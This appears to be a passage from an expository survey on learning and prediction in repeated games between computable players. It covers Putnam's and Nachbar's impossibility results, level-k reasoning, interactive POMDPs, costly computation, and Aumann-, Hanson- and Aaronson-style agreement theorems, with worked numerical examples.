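A cautious designer might try to include every program that Bob could use. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules this out. He aimed it at Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Take any computable prior over endless sequences of heads and tails that gives positive probability to every finite string. The following program prints a sequence that a player program A with this prior never learns to predict:

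1. It asks A for the probability that the next move is heads, given all the moves so far, to within 1/10.
2. If the answer is above 1/2, it shows tails. Otherwise it shows heads.
3. It returns to step 1.

A never gives the next move a probability above 0.6. By the counting argument above, A would have learned to predict the sequence if its prior had given the whole sequence positive probability. The prior therefore gives this computable sequence probability zero.

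The sequence can be simple. Suppose A's prior again gives probability 1/2 to Bob always showing heads and 1/2 to his tossing a fair coin. The first query returns a probability of about 3/4 for heads, so the program shows tails. Only the coin is now possible, and if A returns exactly 1/2 from then on, the program shows heads in every later round. A never learns to predict this sequence of one tails followed by endless heads. The designer can add the sequence to the prior, but the construction then yields another sequence that defeats the new prior.

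In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot shows that a computable prior can become confident about every sequence in a given class exactly when a single program can generate a list that includes them all. No program can list all computable sequences, so Solomonoff's prior, which covers all of them, is not computable.

A weaker requirement is that the prior give the actual next move a probability above 1/2, however slightly. A computable prior can then do as well as any predicting program. It starts each forecast at 1/2, runs the predicting program, and moves the forecast by 1/10ᵏ⁺¹ in the predicted direction if an answer arrives after k steps. One predicting program fails in only a vanishing share of rounds on every computable sequence. After n moves it searches the first log₂ n machines for one that has reproduced every move so far and predicts what that machine prints next, so each machine can cause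 at most one failure.

These slight leanings don't guarantee wins at matching pennies, because Ann's program has to show a coin even when it can't tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2. If it always shows one, some computable sequence of plays beats it in every round.

Meeting the weaker standard can also force a player to use a prior that ignores something she knows. Belot considers self-describing sequences of heads and tails, in which the number of heads before the first tails is the number of a machine that prints the whole sequence. A program can learn to predict all of them by counting the initial heads and running the machine with that number. But a computable prior that favors the correct next symbol at all but finitely many steps of each sequence must give positive probability to the set of sequences that no program can print. Ann would have to use such a prior even if she were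 certain that Bob was a deterministic program.

But Putnam's sequence is a poor model of a rational opponent. It has no payoffs, and it defeats A only because somebody built it from A's code, just as somebody built D to defeat a universal best responder in a single play. An opponent who does not know A's prior cannot construct such a sequence, and in the prisoner's dilemma an opponent may prefer to be predictable. The argument shows that A cannot be prepared for every program, but it does not rule out two rational programs having priors that happen to cover each other.

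### When playing well defeats prediction

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that a player's best response may be a strategy to which the other player's prior gives no probability. In his example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies repeatedly. Each believes the other uses one of three strategies, and gives each some probability: tossing a fair coin every round, always showing heads, or always showing tails. If either player used one of these strategies, the other would learn to predict it.

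But none of the three is a best response to such a prior. Suppose Ann gives each a probability of 1/3 and Bob first shows heads. She now gives heads a probability of 5/6 in the next round, so she should show heads. By the same reasoning, she should show tails if he first shows tails. One best response is therefore to keep showing whatever Bob showed first. If he later changes sides, she concludes that he is tossing a coin, and all her moves are then equally good. Bob wants the coins to differ, so one best response for him is to keep showing the opposite of Ann's first move.

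Suppose both show heads in the first round, so that Ann wins. She goes on showing heads, and Bob shows tails from then on. His second move convinces her that he is tossing a coin, so she gives tails a probability of 1/2 in every later round and loses all of them, while Bob predicts her moves perfectly. With these two strategies, whoever wins the first round loses all the later ones.

If both players tossed coins, each prior would contain a grain of truth. But tossing a coin is a best response only for a player who assigns zero probability to the two constant strategies. For both players to do this, their beliefs must be in equilibrium before play begins.

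*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, published in a journal in 2005) generalises the example. Each player has a set of strategies that the other thinks possible. The sets are learnable if, whenever both players use strategies from them, their forecasts become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds. They are consistent if, for any margin of error, each player's own set contains a strategy that stays within that margin of a best response as play goes on. The third condition, diversity, requires the sets to include simple variants. If one player's set contains a deterministic program, the other's must contain the same program with its moves relabelled in any way, such as heads for tails. If a set contains a randomising strategy, it must also contain a deterministic one that chooses only among moves the randomising strategy plays with substantial probability.

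In a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions. The proof pairs every strategy with what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the twin of a definite strategy s for Ann is a strategy for Bob that predicts each move of s and shows the other side. If Ann uses s and Bob uses its twin, she loses every round. By learnability, she comes to foresee this, and she could then raise her expected payoff from −1 to 0 per round by tossing a coin. So s is not a best response to any belief that would let her learn to predict its twin. By diversity, Bob's set contains the twin, so no definite strategy in Ann's set is a best response. A strategy that randomises is not a best response either, because it could be optimal only if the definite strategies it mixes were optimal too.

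The twin only has to be a simple variant of a program that Bob already thinks Ann might use, so its builder, unlike the builder of Putnam's sequence, does not need to know her prior.

When players care little about the future, the theorem covers every game in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. It holds however patient the players are in some games, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma when players are impatient, because an impatient player can always defect, whatever she believes.

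Any standard limit on complexity produces sets that satisfy diversity, whether it admits only strategies that remember the last few rounds, only finite automata, or all Turing machines. A near-best response to a prior that covers such a set must therefore exceed the limit. If Ann's prior covers every computable strategy, neither the prior nor any near-best response to it is computable. If her prior is computable, she can compute a near-best response, but the prior leaves out some programs. If her prior and Bob's each cover only finite automata, at least one of them will need a more powerful strategy to play nearly optimally, and the other's prior will exclude that strategy.

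One of the three conditions must be dropped. Without learnability, the players may never predict each other. Dropping consistency gives models such as fictitious play, in which each player is certain that the other tosses a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. In matching pennies, both players come to expect heads half the time, and heads does come up half the time, although typically neither ever randomises. In some larger games, play cycles in ways that an outsider can see but the players never notice. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain of being "more sophisticated than his opponent".

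He would rather give up diversity, since a sensible player might use the payoffs to rule out some strategies. The cost is that the priors must leave out the right strategies for each game, so part of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain has to happen before play starts. (Some classes of strategies do satisfy the grain of truth condition, but they rely on reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.)

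### A known opponent with no computable best response

Even a player who knows the opponent's program may be unable to compute a best response. Nachbar and William Zame proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) that this happens in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

The sets Y and Z from the discussion of beliefs about programs' outputs provide an example. Programs in Y return 1 when run on their own text, programs in Z return 0, and no program that always halts can separate the two sets. Suppose that each round matters half as much to Ann as the one before. With Howard's payoffs, defecting always gains her 1 in the same round, and Bob's cooperation is always worth 2 to her. Treat her move in the k-th odd round as an answer about program k, with cooperation meaning "Y" and defection meaning "Z". Bob's program does the following:

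1. In each even round, it copies Ann's move from the round before.
2. In each odd round, it checks whether one particular program, run on its own text, halts after exactly a certain number of steps. Its schedule eventually covers every program and every number of steps, but reaches a program only after Ann has given her answer about it.
3. If the program halts at that step and shows Ann's answer to be wrong, Bob's program defects in that round. Otherwise it cooperates.

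Ann should defect in even rounds, because her moves there don't affect what Bob's program does. In an odd round, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her payoff in the next round by 2, which is worth exactly 1 to her now. Only the punishments can therefore make one answer better than the other. Each punishment lowers her total payoff, however late it comes, so a best response must give the right answer about every program in Y and Z. A program that did this would separate the two sets, which is impossible.

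Ann loses very little by settling for a near-best response. If her program runs only those of Bob's checks that fall within ten rounds of each answer, later punishments reduce its payoff by less than 0.004 in total, counted from any point in the game. Nachbar notes that a near-best response to a computable belief is always computable, and that for players who keep to near-best responses, a modified version of Kalai and Lehrer's argument still leads to approximate equilibrium. Giving up exact optimality therefore gets round this theorem with little loss of payoff, though it does not remove the conflict between prediction and optimisation.

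### Rational players with private payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' priors or how they learn from each other's moves. Their main example is matching pennies with slightly uncertain payoffs. Before the first round, a random draw adds a small amount to each of the game's eight payoffs. The amounts are independent and come from a continuous distribution that both players know, but each player sees only his or her own payoffs. The players, who may be patient or impatient, then repeat the game forever and always best respond exactly.

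A player learns to predict the opponent if the average squared gap between the player's forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

James Jordan had already given the core of the argument in 1993, for players who care only about the current round. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite moves, so both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. An exactly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have the same expected payoff.

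Suppose the draw gives Ann 1.03 when both show heads, 0.99 when both show tails, −1.01 when she alone shows heads and −0.98 when she alone shows tails. She is indifferent only if her probability for Bob showing heads is exactly 200/401. Her forecast depends on the moves so far, and there are only countably many finite records of play, so she can make only countably many forecasts. A continuous draw therefore has zero probability of making her indifferent at any of them.

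Foster and Young show that patient players cannot instead rely on predictable threats and rewards without randomising, because the payoffs always sum to nearly zero. Each player can expect about zero by tossing a coin, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than that. If Ann were almost certain to show heads, Bob could exceed this limit by winning about 1 immediately and tossing a coin from then on. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero. The argument makes no assumptions about computation, so a faster program or one with an uncomputable prior would do no better.

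The standard of prediction may be unfair. If Bob's move depends on payoffs Ann can't see, a forecast of 1/2 may be the best she can make, yet it counts as an error whenever he is certain to show heads. Nachbar says that in games with private information, requiring players to predict the opponent's actual strategy can be too strict. They could instead learn the rule that connects each possible set of private payoffs to a strategy. Ann would then understand how opponents like Bob behave on average but might still predict Bob's own behaviour incorrectly.

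Another way to avoid the problem is to drop exact rationality. With the payoffs above and a forecast of 1/2, tossing a coin gives Ann only 0.0025 less per round than her best move. If she and Bob both accept losses that small, they can toss coins forever and predict each other's probabilities perfectly, but something must first lead them to do so. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young study players who hold a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, respond to it almost optimally, and often test it against recent moves. When the hypothesis fails a test, they adopt a new one. Such a program could recover from a list that omits its opponent, but its later beliefs would no longer follow from its built-in prior by conditioning.

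## Limited depth of reasoning and costly computation, 2005 to 2025

The theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young concern players that try to predict opponents as sophisticated as themselves. A designer can avoid this situation by letting a program model only programs simpler than itself. The designer can also lower the program's payoff as it computes more, so that it has a reason to stop. Since 2005, researchers have developed both ideas for players that hold probability beliefs about each other.

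### Levels of reasoning

A level-0 program follows a fixed rule or moves at random, without modelling other players. A level-1 program has beliefs about level-0 programs and best responds to them. A level-k program models only programs of lower levels, so every chain of predictions ends after at most k steps.

Suppose that level-0 programs for matching pennies always show heads, and that every other program expects an opponent exactly one level below it. Ann wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ, so their programs make these moves:

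| Level | Ann's program | Bob's program |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | heads | heads |
| **1** | heads | tails |
| **2** | tails | tails |
| **3** | tails | heads |
| **4** | heads | heads |

Level 4 repeats level 0, so the moves cycle and further reasoning never settles on one. It can even hurt a player, since Ann's level-2 program beats Bob's level-1 program but her level-4 program loses to it.

A program can instead allow for opponents at several levels. In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) assume that a player is at level k with probability e^−λ λᵏ/k!, a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If λ is 1.5, the probabilities of levels 0 to 3 are about 0.22, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.13. A level-k program considers only the levels below its own and scales their probabilities up to sum to one. Ann's level-2 program therefore assigns probability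 0.4 to Bob being at level 0 and 0.6 to his being at level 1. It expects tails with probability 0.6, so it shows tails.

The cycle disappears with these weights, and both players' programs show tails at every level from 2 up. But if λ is 3, Bob's level-3 program assigns a probability of only 0.47 to Ann showing heads, so it shows heads.

Zhu and colleagues let the program learn λ. The program represents its uncertainty about λ as a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b. After m rounds in which the opponent played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the new mean is (a + k₁ + ... + kₘ)/(b + m). If a is 3 and b is 2, the program starts with an estimate of 1.5, and seeing levels 1, 2 and 2 raises it to 8/5 = 1.6. The formula assumes the program can tell which level the opponent used. In the example with λ = 1.5, all of Bob's programs from level 1 up show tails, so when the program sees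 tails it can infer only that he is not at level 0. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how much this matters in practice.

A depth limit also makes the built-in prior exclude some programs. If Ann's and Bob's programs are both at level 3, each gives probability zero to the program it is playing. Each prior may still contain a grain of truth, because a simpler program may make the same moves as the excluded one. With λ = 1.5, Bob's level-3 program at first gives probability 0.69 to Ann showing heads, and loses the first round. But it gives the other 0.31 to a level-2 program that always shows tails, as Ann's does, so it can predict her after that round.

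### Tracking another program's beliefs

Over many rounds, a program must also track changes in what its opponent believes. The standard model of a single decision maker in an uncertain environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a hidden state, actions that may change the state, observations that give imperfect information about it, and rewards. The decision maker assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation.

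*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) extends the POMDP to several players. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state includes a model of the other player. The model may be a simple rule, such as a finite automaton, or a type in Harsanyi's sense, with its own beliefs and preferences. Players cannot read or directly alter each other's models, so each has to infer the other's beliefs from what it observes.

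Suppose program A takes action a and then observes o. Its new probability that the physical state is s′ and that B's model is m′ is proportional to the sum, over every earlier state s, earlier model m and possible action b of B's, of

P(s, m) × P(b | m) × P(s′ | s, a, b) × P(o | s′, a, b) × P(m′ | m, s′, a, b).

The first factor is A's old belief. A finds the second by solving B's decision problem and dividing the probability equally among B's best actions. The third is the chance that the two actions lead to s′, and the fourth is the chance that A then observes o. A finds the last by working out how B would update its beliefs after each observation B might have made.

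Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Finding the prize has a payoff of 10 and finding the tiger has a payoff of −100. A player can also listen, which has a payoff of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves behind a randomly chosen door before the next round.

Let B be a level-0 program that ignores A and looks only one round ahead. It opens a door only when it is more than 90 percent sure of the prize, because at 90 percent the expected payoff is 9 − 10 = −1, the same as for listening. Both programs start with a probability of 1/2 for each side, and A knows this about B. In the first round both listen, and A hears a growl from the left. Calculated as in the earlier example of two signals about a coin, A's beliefs are then:

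| | B gives left 0.85 | B gives left 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiger is on the left** | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| **Tiger is on the right** | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

A gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.745 to B believing the same. Suppose both listen again and A hears another growl from the left, which makes A 97 percent sure. A also calculates a 0.745 probability that B has heard two growls from the same side. If so, B is also 97 percent sure where the tiger is and will open a door in the next round. This gives A a good reason to open the right-hand door at once, since the tiger will probably move if A waits.

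Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare their method with a program that treats B as background noise, always expecting it to open each door with probability 0.1. With their method, A starts with no idea what B believes. After one growl, with two rounds left, A calculates that B will listen with probability 0.966. These better predictions raise A's expected payoff.

If beliefs are nested without end, a program can only approach the correct update asymptotically. If the nesting is finite, the calculation ends, but it can take very long. If A considers up to M models at each of l levels, it must solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, so ten models at each of four levels require about 10,000. No algorithm exactly solves every POMDP with an endless future, so a depth limit alone does not make A's best response computable. As in Nachbar and Zame's repeated games, A must also settle for a nearly optimal plan,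 which it can compute.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to handle beliefs by replacing each distribution with a random sample of cases. Each case contains a physical state and a model of the other player, whose beliefs are also represented by a sample. The method does not reduce the number of plans the program has to compare.

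A program that is unsure of its opponent's level faces a POMDP in which the level is part of the hidden state. Zhu and colleagues use a different shortcut, in which the program calculates how good each action would be against each level if it knew the level, then averages the results. This is always computable, but it gives no value to information about the opponent, so the program would never defect merely to find out whether Bob uses tit-for-tat or always cooperates.

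### Programs that call each other

Nested reasoning is easy to write as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and can discard runs that fail a condition. Stuhlmüller and Goodman described this approach in 2014, and in 2025 Chandra and colleagues presented memo, a programming language designed for it.

Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet but cannot communicate. Without thinking about each other, each would go to the park with probability 0.6 and to the station with probability 0.4. Ann's program at level k is:

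```
ann(k):
    repeat:
        place = park with probability 0.6, otherwise station
        if k = 0: return place
        if bob(k - 1) = place: return place
```

Bob's program is the same, except that it calls `ann(k - 1)`. At level 1, Ann's program picks a place, simulates Bob, and starts again unless he goes to the same place. Both choose the park with probability 0.36 and the station with probability 0.16, so the program returns the park with probability 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. At level 2 the answer is 0.77, and at level 9 it is 0.98. (A best responder would already go to the park for certain at level 1. This program only leans towards it.)

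Each simulated Bob runs his own simulations of Ann, so each extra level of reasoning roughly doubles the computation. Without the counter k, the two programs would call each other forever unless they had access to something like a reflective oracle.

One can also treat such a loop as a set of equations and solve it. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, represent each way of thinking about a game as a block in a network. Every block gives probabilities for which block each player uses to decide, and a block may refer back to itself. In their example, experts have advised two baseball managers. Each manager gives probability 0.7 to the other following the advice, and 0.3 to the other best responding to beliefs of exactly this kind. (The payoffs printed in the paper do not fit the equilibrium it reports, since they make one of the manager's two options worse whatever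 the other does.)

The same structure works in matching pennies, where Ann wins if the pennies match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose advisers have told both players to show heads, and each player believes with probability 0.7 that the other will obey. Ann then expects Bob to show heads with probability at least 0.7, whatever he would do if he reasoned instead of obeying, so she shows heads. By the same argument Bob shows tails, so the loop in their reasoning about each other causes no trouble.

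If the probability of obeying is only 0.4, the answer does depend on the loop. Let x be the probability that a reasoning player shows heads. Each player expects heads from the other with probability 0.4 + 0.6x and is willing to randomise only if this equals 1/2, so x = 1/6. No finite number of levels of reasoning leads to this answer, because step-by-step best responses cycle as before.

Gal and Pfeffer convert every network into a finite game, which always has a Nash equilibrium, and find one. Their method needs no depth limit, but it assumes that the players' beliefs about each other are already in equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, as in the meeting game, the program also has to pick one. The approach can still be useful against unknown opponents. Gal and Pfeffer report that their rock-paper-scissors program outperformed the top entries in a competition between automatic players.

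### Which long chains of belief are easy

A flat limit on depth applies equally to all long chains of belief, although some are much easier to follow than others. Two people making eye contact each believe that they are doing so, that the other believes it, that the other believes they believe it, and so on. They don't have to work through these statements one at a time. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012) extends Harsanyi's types to players who reason to a limited depth but can still hold endless chains of belief like this one.

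In Harsanyi's model, a type has a probability for every event concerning the other player's type. Kets lets a type group several of the other player's types together and have probabilities only for the groups. In one of her examples, Ann and Bob are uncertain whether some quantity is high or low. Each has four possible types, and each type is certain of two things:

| Type | The quantity is | The other player's type is |
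|---|---|---|
| **1** | high | 1 or 2 |
| **2** | high | 3 or 4 |
| **3** | low | 1 or 2 |
| **4** | low | 3 or 4 |

Suppose Ann is of type 1. She is certain that the quantity is high and that Bob is of type 1 or 2. Both types are certain that the quantity is high, so she is certain that Bob believes it is. But Bob's type 1 thinks Ann believes the quantity is high, while his type 2 thinks she believes it is low. Ann does not assign separate probabilities to these two types, so she has no beliefs beyond the second level.

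Now suppose that all four types are also certain that Ann and Bob have eye contact, and that a fifth type is certain they do not. Ann's type 1 is certain that Bob is one of the first four types, so she is certain that he believes they have eye contact, that he believes she believes it, and so on without end. All these statements are true of the same group of types, so by assigning that group one probability, she has a belief about every statement. Kets proves that a player of finite depth can have a belief about a high-level event exactly when it is the same event as one of sufficiently low level.

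A player program could use this result by simplifying a query before deciding whether it is too deep to answer. Simplifying is easy with a small table of types, because the program only has to compare lists. In a richer language, the program may be unable to determine that two descriptions refer to the same event.

### Paying for computation

A depth limit stops a program after a fixed number of levels of reasoning, whether or not the next level would be worth computing. In the machine games of Halpern and Pass, each player chooses a Turing machine, and the players' payoffs depend on the machines' complexity as well as their moves, so extra computation can lower a player's payoff. Complexity may mean running time, memory or program length, and it can vary with the input.

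In one of their examples, a single player receives a random 31-digit odd number and must either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining earns 1. An idealised player would always work out the answer. If calculating reduces the payoff by 2, the best machine always declines. Saying "not prime" without calculating would be right about 97 percent of the time, but the errors would reduce the average payoff by about 29.

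A game can lose its only equilibrium if computation reduces the players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, and in equilibrium both players choose each move with probability one third. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2018) subtract a small amount ε from a player's payoff for using a machine that randomises. Before this subtraction, the machine's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the moves it mixes. At least one of those moves must do as well as the average, and a machine that always makes that move avoids losing ε. Neither player will therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one of them could do better by switching moves, so the game has no equilibrium.

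The argument works however small ε is, but when ε is small, the practical loss is small too. If ε is 0.01 and both players choose each move with probability one third, neither can gain more than 0.01 by changing machines.

Halpern and Pass's theorem that an equilibrium exists assumes that randomising itself does not reduce a player's payoff. The players must choose from a finite set of deterministic machines. They may use any computable random method to pick one, with a deduction from their payoff only for the machine they pick. The game must also have finitely many types, and its probabilities and payoffs must be computable. Choosing a machine is then an ordinary finite game of the kind covered by Prasad's theorem. The assumption about randomising is natural under Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies, because nobody has to toss a coin.

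A penalty for using memory can also make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Halpern and Pass use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, −3 each for mutual defection, and 5 and −5 when only one player defects. Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 over cooperating throughout. But a machine needs memory to count the rounds, whereas it can play tit-for-tat without memory because it receives the opponent's last move as an input. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round, a gain of 2 in round 100 is worth about 0.00005 at the start. Even a tiny memory penalty outweighs this gain and makes tit-for-tat a best response to itself.

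In Rubinstein's 1986 model, by contrast, players gave up cooperation because they could save states by removing their ability to punish. Here, tit-for-tat has no extra states to remove. Whether costly computation supports cooperation therefore depends on what the model counts as a cost.

This freedom is also a weakness of the theory. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any computable way of playing becomes an equilibrium if the computational penalty on every alternative is large enough. They reply that people do keep to inferior strategies because switching takes effort. For the prisoner's dilemma, they suggest testing whether players behave differently when shown how many rounds remain.

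Charges for computation affect a program's beliefs as well as its moves. Suppose a program must guess which of two equally likely states is true, and is charged for each signal it reads. Each signal is right with probability 0.8. After two signals that agree, the program is 94 percent sure, and a third could not change its guess. Unless the charge is very small, the program does best to ignore all later signals. Halpern and Pass offer this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions.

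However, players in Halpern and Pass's model lose no utility for the computation needed to choose a machine, or to work out the probabilities on which the choice depends. Judging how likely a machine is to halt within 10,000 steps, for example, takes computation. Halpern and Pass leave this as an open problem, and note that once computing probabilities reduces utility, it is no longer clear what an optimal decision is.

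### Deciding how far to reason

Any fixed depth limit can seem arbitrary. Kets points out that for every k, an action that is best given a player's first k levels of belief may stop being best when one more level is added. A program could choose its own limit by comparing the benefit of another level with the computation it requires. But the comparison also takes computation, so the program must first decide how much to use on it, and that decision takes computation too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, sets out to show that this regress need not defeat a theory of limited rationality.

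In an example based on an earlier one, a player can take $100 or a payment of $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The digits determine whether the number is prime, but a player who has not done the calculation treats both answers as possible. If someone picked the number at random from the odd 500-digit numbers, it has about a 1 in 575 chance of being prime. Without calculating, the player should choose the uncertain payment, which is worth about $199.65 on average. A perfect test would raise this by only 17 cents.

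This limits the average gain from the whole regress to 17 cents by the player's own probabilities, no matter how long the player thinks about the number or about how to think about it. A player who stops at once therefore loses very little. But in matching pennies, another level of reasoning may turn a loss into a win, a difference of 2, so this kind of bound gives a program much less reason to stop.

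Lipman's own solution is more general. He starts with the available actions and the player's uncertainty about them, then adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as testing whether the number is prime. The player may also be unsure how long the test takes, so Lipman adds that uncertainty, then the procedures for reducing it, and so on.

An infinite sequence of steps does not always complete the process, because a procedure could use one calculation from the first step, one from the second, and so on, and would then not appear at any finite step. Lipman therefore gathers everything built so far and continues from there. He proves that if each calculation is limited in how many kinds of uncertainty it can draw on, the process eventually has nothing left to add. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if each calculation draws on only finitely many kinds of uncertainty and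 has finitely many possible outcomes, and the number of calculations in a procedure has a finite bound. A player program that must move by a deadline can meet these conditions.

At that point, the model includes every option for further thought and all the player's uncertainty about those options. Lipman argues that it is then consistent to say the player chooses the option that seems best, however mistaken the player may be. A program that stops at level 2 can be rational in this sense if it expects that level 3 would not be worth the computation. The player does not have to think through the infinite sequence that the theorist builds.

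This shows that a depth limit can be a rational choice, but not what the limit should be. Lipman takes the player's perceptions as given and calls the formation of priors an important and difficult problem. He expects even the presentation of a game to matter. In a list of 45,000 strategies, a player is likely to notice that the first is worse than the second, but may not notice that it is worse than one in row 20,000. For a program, these perceptions are part of the built-in prior, so the designer still has to decide how useful the program will expect further reasoning to be. The program cannot settle this completely by reasoning, because in Lipman's model no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

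## How consistent a finite program's beliefs can be, 2003 to 2026

Lipman's player may stop thinking early and still be rational, but a program that stops early may give answers that conflict with one another or with those of a second program that has the same prior and evidence. Game theory usually rules out the first kind of conflict by assuming that each player's beliefs are coherent, and the second by assuming that the players share a common prior.

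### Agreeing to disagree

Somebody draws a number from 1 to 9 at random. Ann learns only whether it lies in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it lies in 1–4, lies in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows what the other can learn, and each wants the probability that the number is 3 or 4. The number is in fact 1, so Ann's probability is 1/3 and Bob's is 1/2. They take turns to announce their probabilities:

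1. Ann announces 1/3. She would have announced 0 if the number were above 6, so Bob can rule that out, but he already knew it.
2. Bob announces 1/2. He would have announced 0 if the number were 5 or 6, so Ann can rule those out, but she already knew that too.
3. Ann announces 1/3 again. If the number were 4, Bob's announcement would have made her certain of it. Bob can therefore rule out 4.
4. Bob announces 1/3.

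Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two players have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

The proof starts with M, the strongest event that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. M consists of whole groups of states that Ann cannot tell apart. Her probability for the event in question must be the same number p in every group, or p would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of that event given M is an average of her probabilities across the groups, so it is also p. Because Bob has the same prior, the same argument with his groups shows that this probability equals his own, q, so p equals q.

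Without a common prior, the last step fails. Suppose the earlier programs A and B each receive a signal about a coin, and each signal is right with probability 0.8. A's signal is heads and B's is tails. After they announce their probabilities, each program knows both signals, which cancel out. If both priors for heads were 0.5, both programs end at 0.5. If A's prior was 0.5 but B's was 0.2, A ends at 0.5 and B at 0.2, and further announcements don't change either probability.

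Players can agree without having pooled what they know. If Ann sees how one fair coin landed and Bob sees how another landed, each gives probability 1/2 to the coins matching. They agree before either has spoken, although their combined information would tell them whether the coins match.

### Programs that share a prior but make errors

Aumann assumed that players never miscalculate. The economist Robin Hanson dropped that assumption in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), which is about two agents that want to follow a common prior but cannot because their computing power is limited.

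Let A and B both have a prior of 0.5 for heads, and let both see the same signal. A calculates correctly. B uses a quicker method that always comes out 0.1 too low:

| | After a heads signal | After a tails signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's belief in heads** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **B's belief in heads** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The programs can know each other's answers and still disagree if each trusts its own calculation. But if it is common knowledge that A's estimate is at least 0.1 above B's, then A's average estimate over all the states consistent with that common knowledge is also at least 0.1 above B's. Their average errors therefore differ by at least 0.1 and can't both be zero. Hanson's theorem applies this to the agents' beliefs. If they agree that their estimates meet certain easily computed consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they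 also agree to disagree, by a similar amount, about an average error.

An average error does not depend on which signal arrived, so private evidence about the coin does not help anyone find it. Anyone can find B's average error by running B on both signals, averaging its answers to get 0.4, and comparing that with the prior of 0.5. Hanson concludes that differing information is not the fundamental source of such disagreements. He made the point more bluntly in the title of an early draft, "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information", which he announced online in *Re: Opinions as Evidence* (Hanson 1997).

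So if A and B share a prior, checking each other's calculations might settle their dispute, but exchanging evidence will not. A large program could have too many possible inputs to check them all, but a few thousand drawn at random from the prior would usually be enough to estimate its average error to within a few hundredths, as long as somebody can work out the right answer for each. This is possible for the coin, but not for a quantity that is itself too hard to compute.

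### The cost of reaching agreement

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that his initial conjecture, that agreement takes too long, was mostly wrong. He considers two players with a common prior who take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. Each message can be as short as two bits if the number of messages increases by a constant factor.

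The bound relies on a fact that Aaronson credits to Hanson. Once Alice has announced her estimate, she must expect Bob's revised estimate to equal hers on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90 percent. She should then expect his new estimate to average 90 percent, rather than expect him to rise to 10 or 15 percent out of politeness.

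Bob's new estimate equals Alice's plus a deviation that averages zero whatever she announced, so the average square of his estimate, taken over the prior, exceeds that of hers by the average squared deviation. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by at least δε². The same thing happens when Alice revises her estimate in turn. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square never exceeds 1, and at most 1/(δε²) such rises can occur.

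The bound on the number of messages does not depend on how much the players know, so it is the same whether each knows ten facts or a million. This is possible only because the players, like Ann and Bob with their two coins, are trying to agree and not to be right. If each holds a string of n bits and they want to know the value of an arbitrary function of both strings, even roughly, they will generally have to exchange on the order of n bits.

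Calculation is the harder part. If a state of the world takes 10,000 bits to describe, a perfect Bayesian has to average over 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Aaronson's players draw random samples instead. He assumes they have one subroutine that picks a random state compatible with what a player initially knows, and another that computes the quantity being estimated in any given state. Sampling alone fails when a player's exact estimate lies on the border between two messages, for the same reason that Ann's program could wait forever when q was exactly one half. The players therefore add random noise to their messages, which hides small errors.

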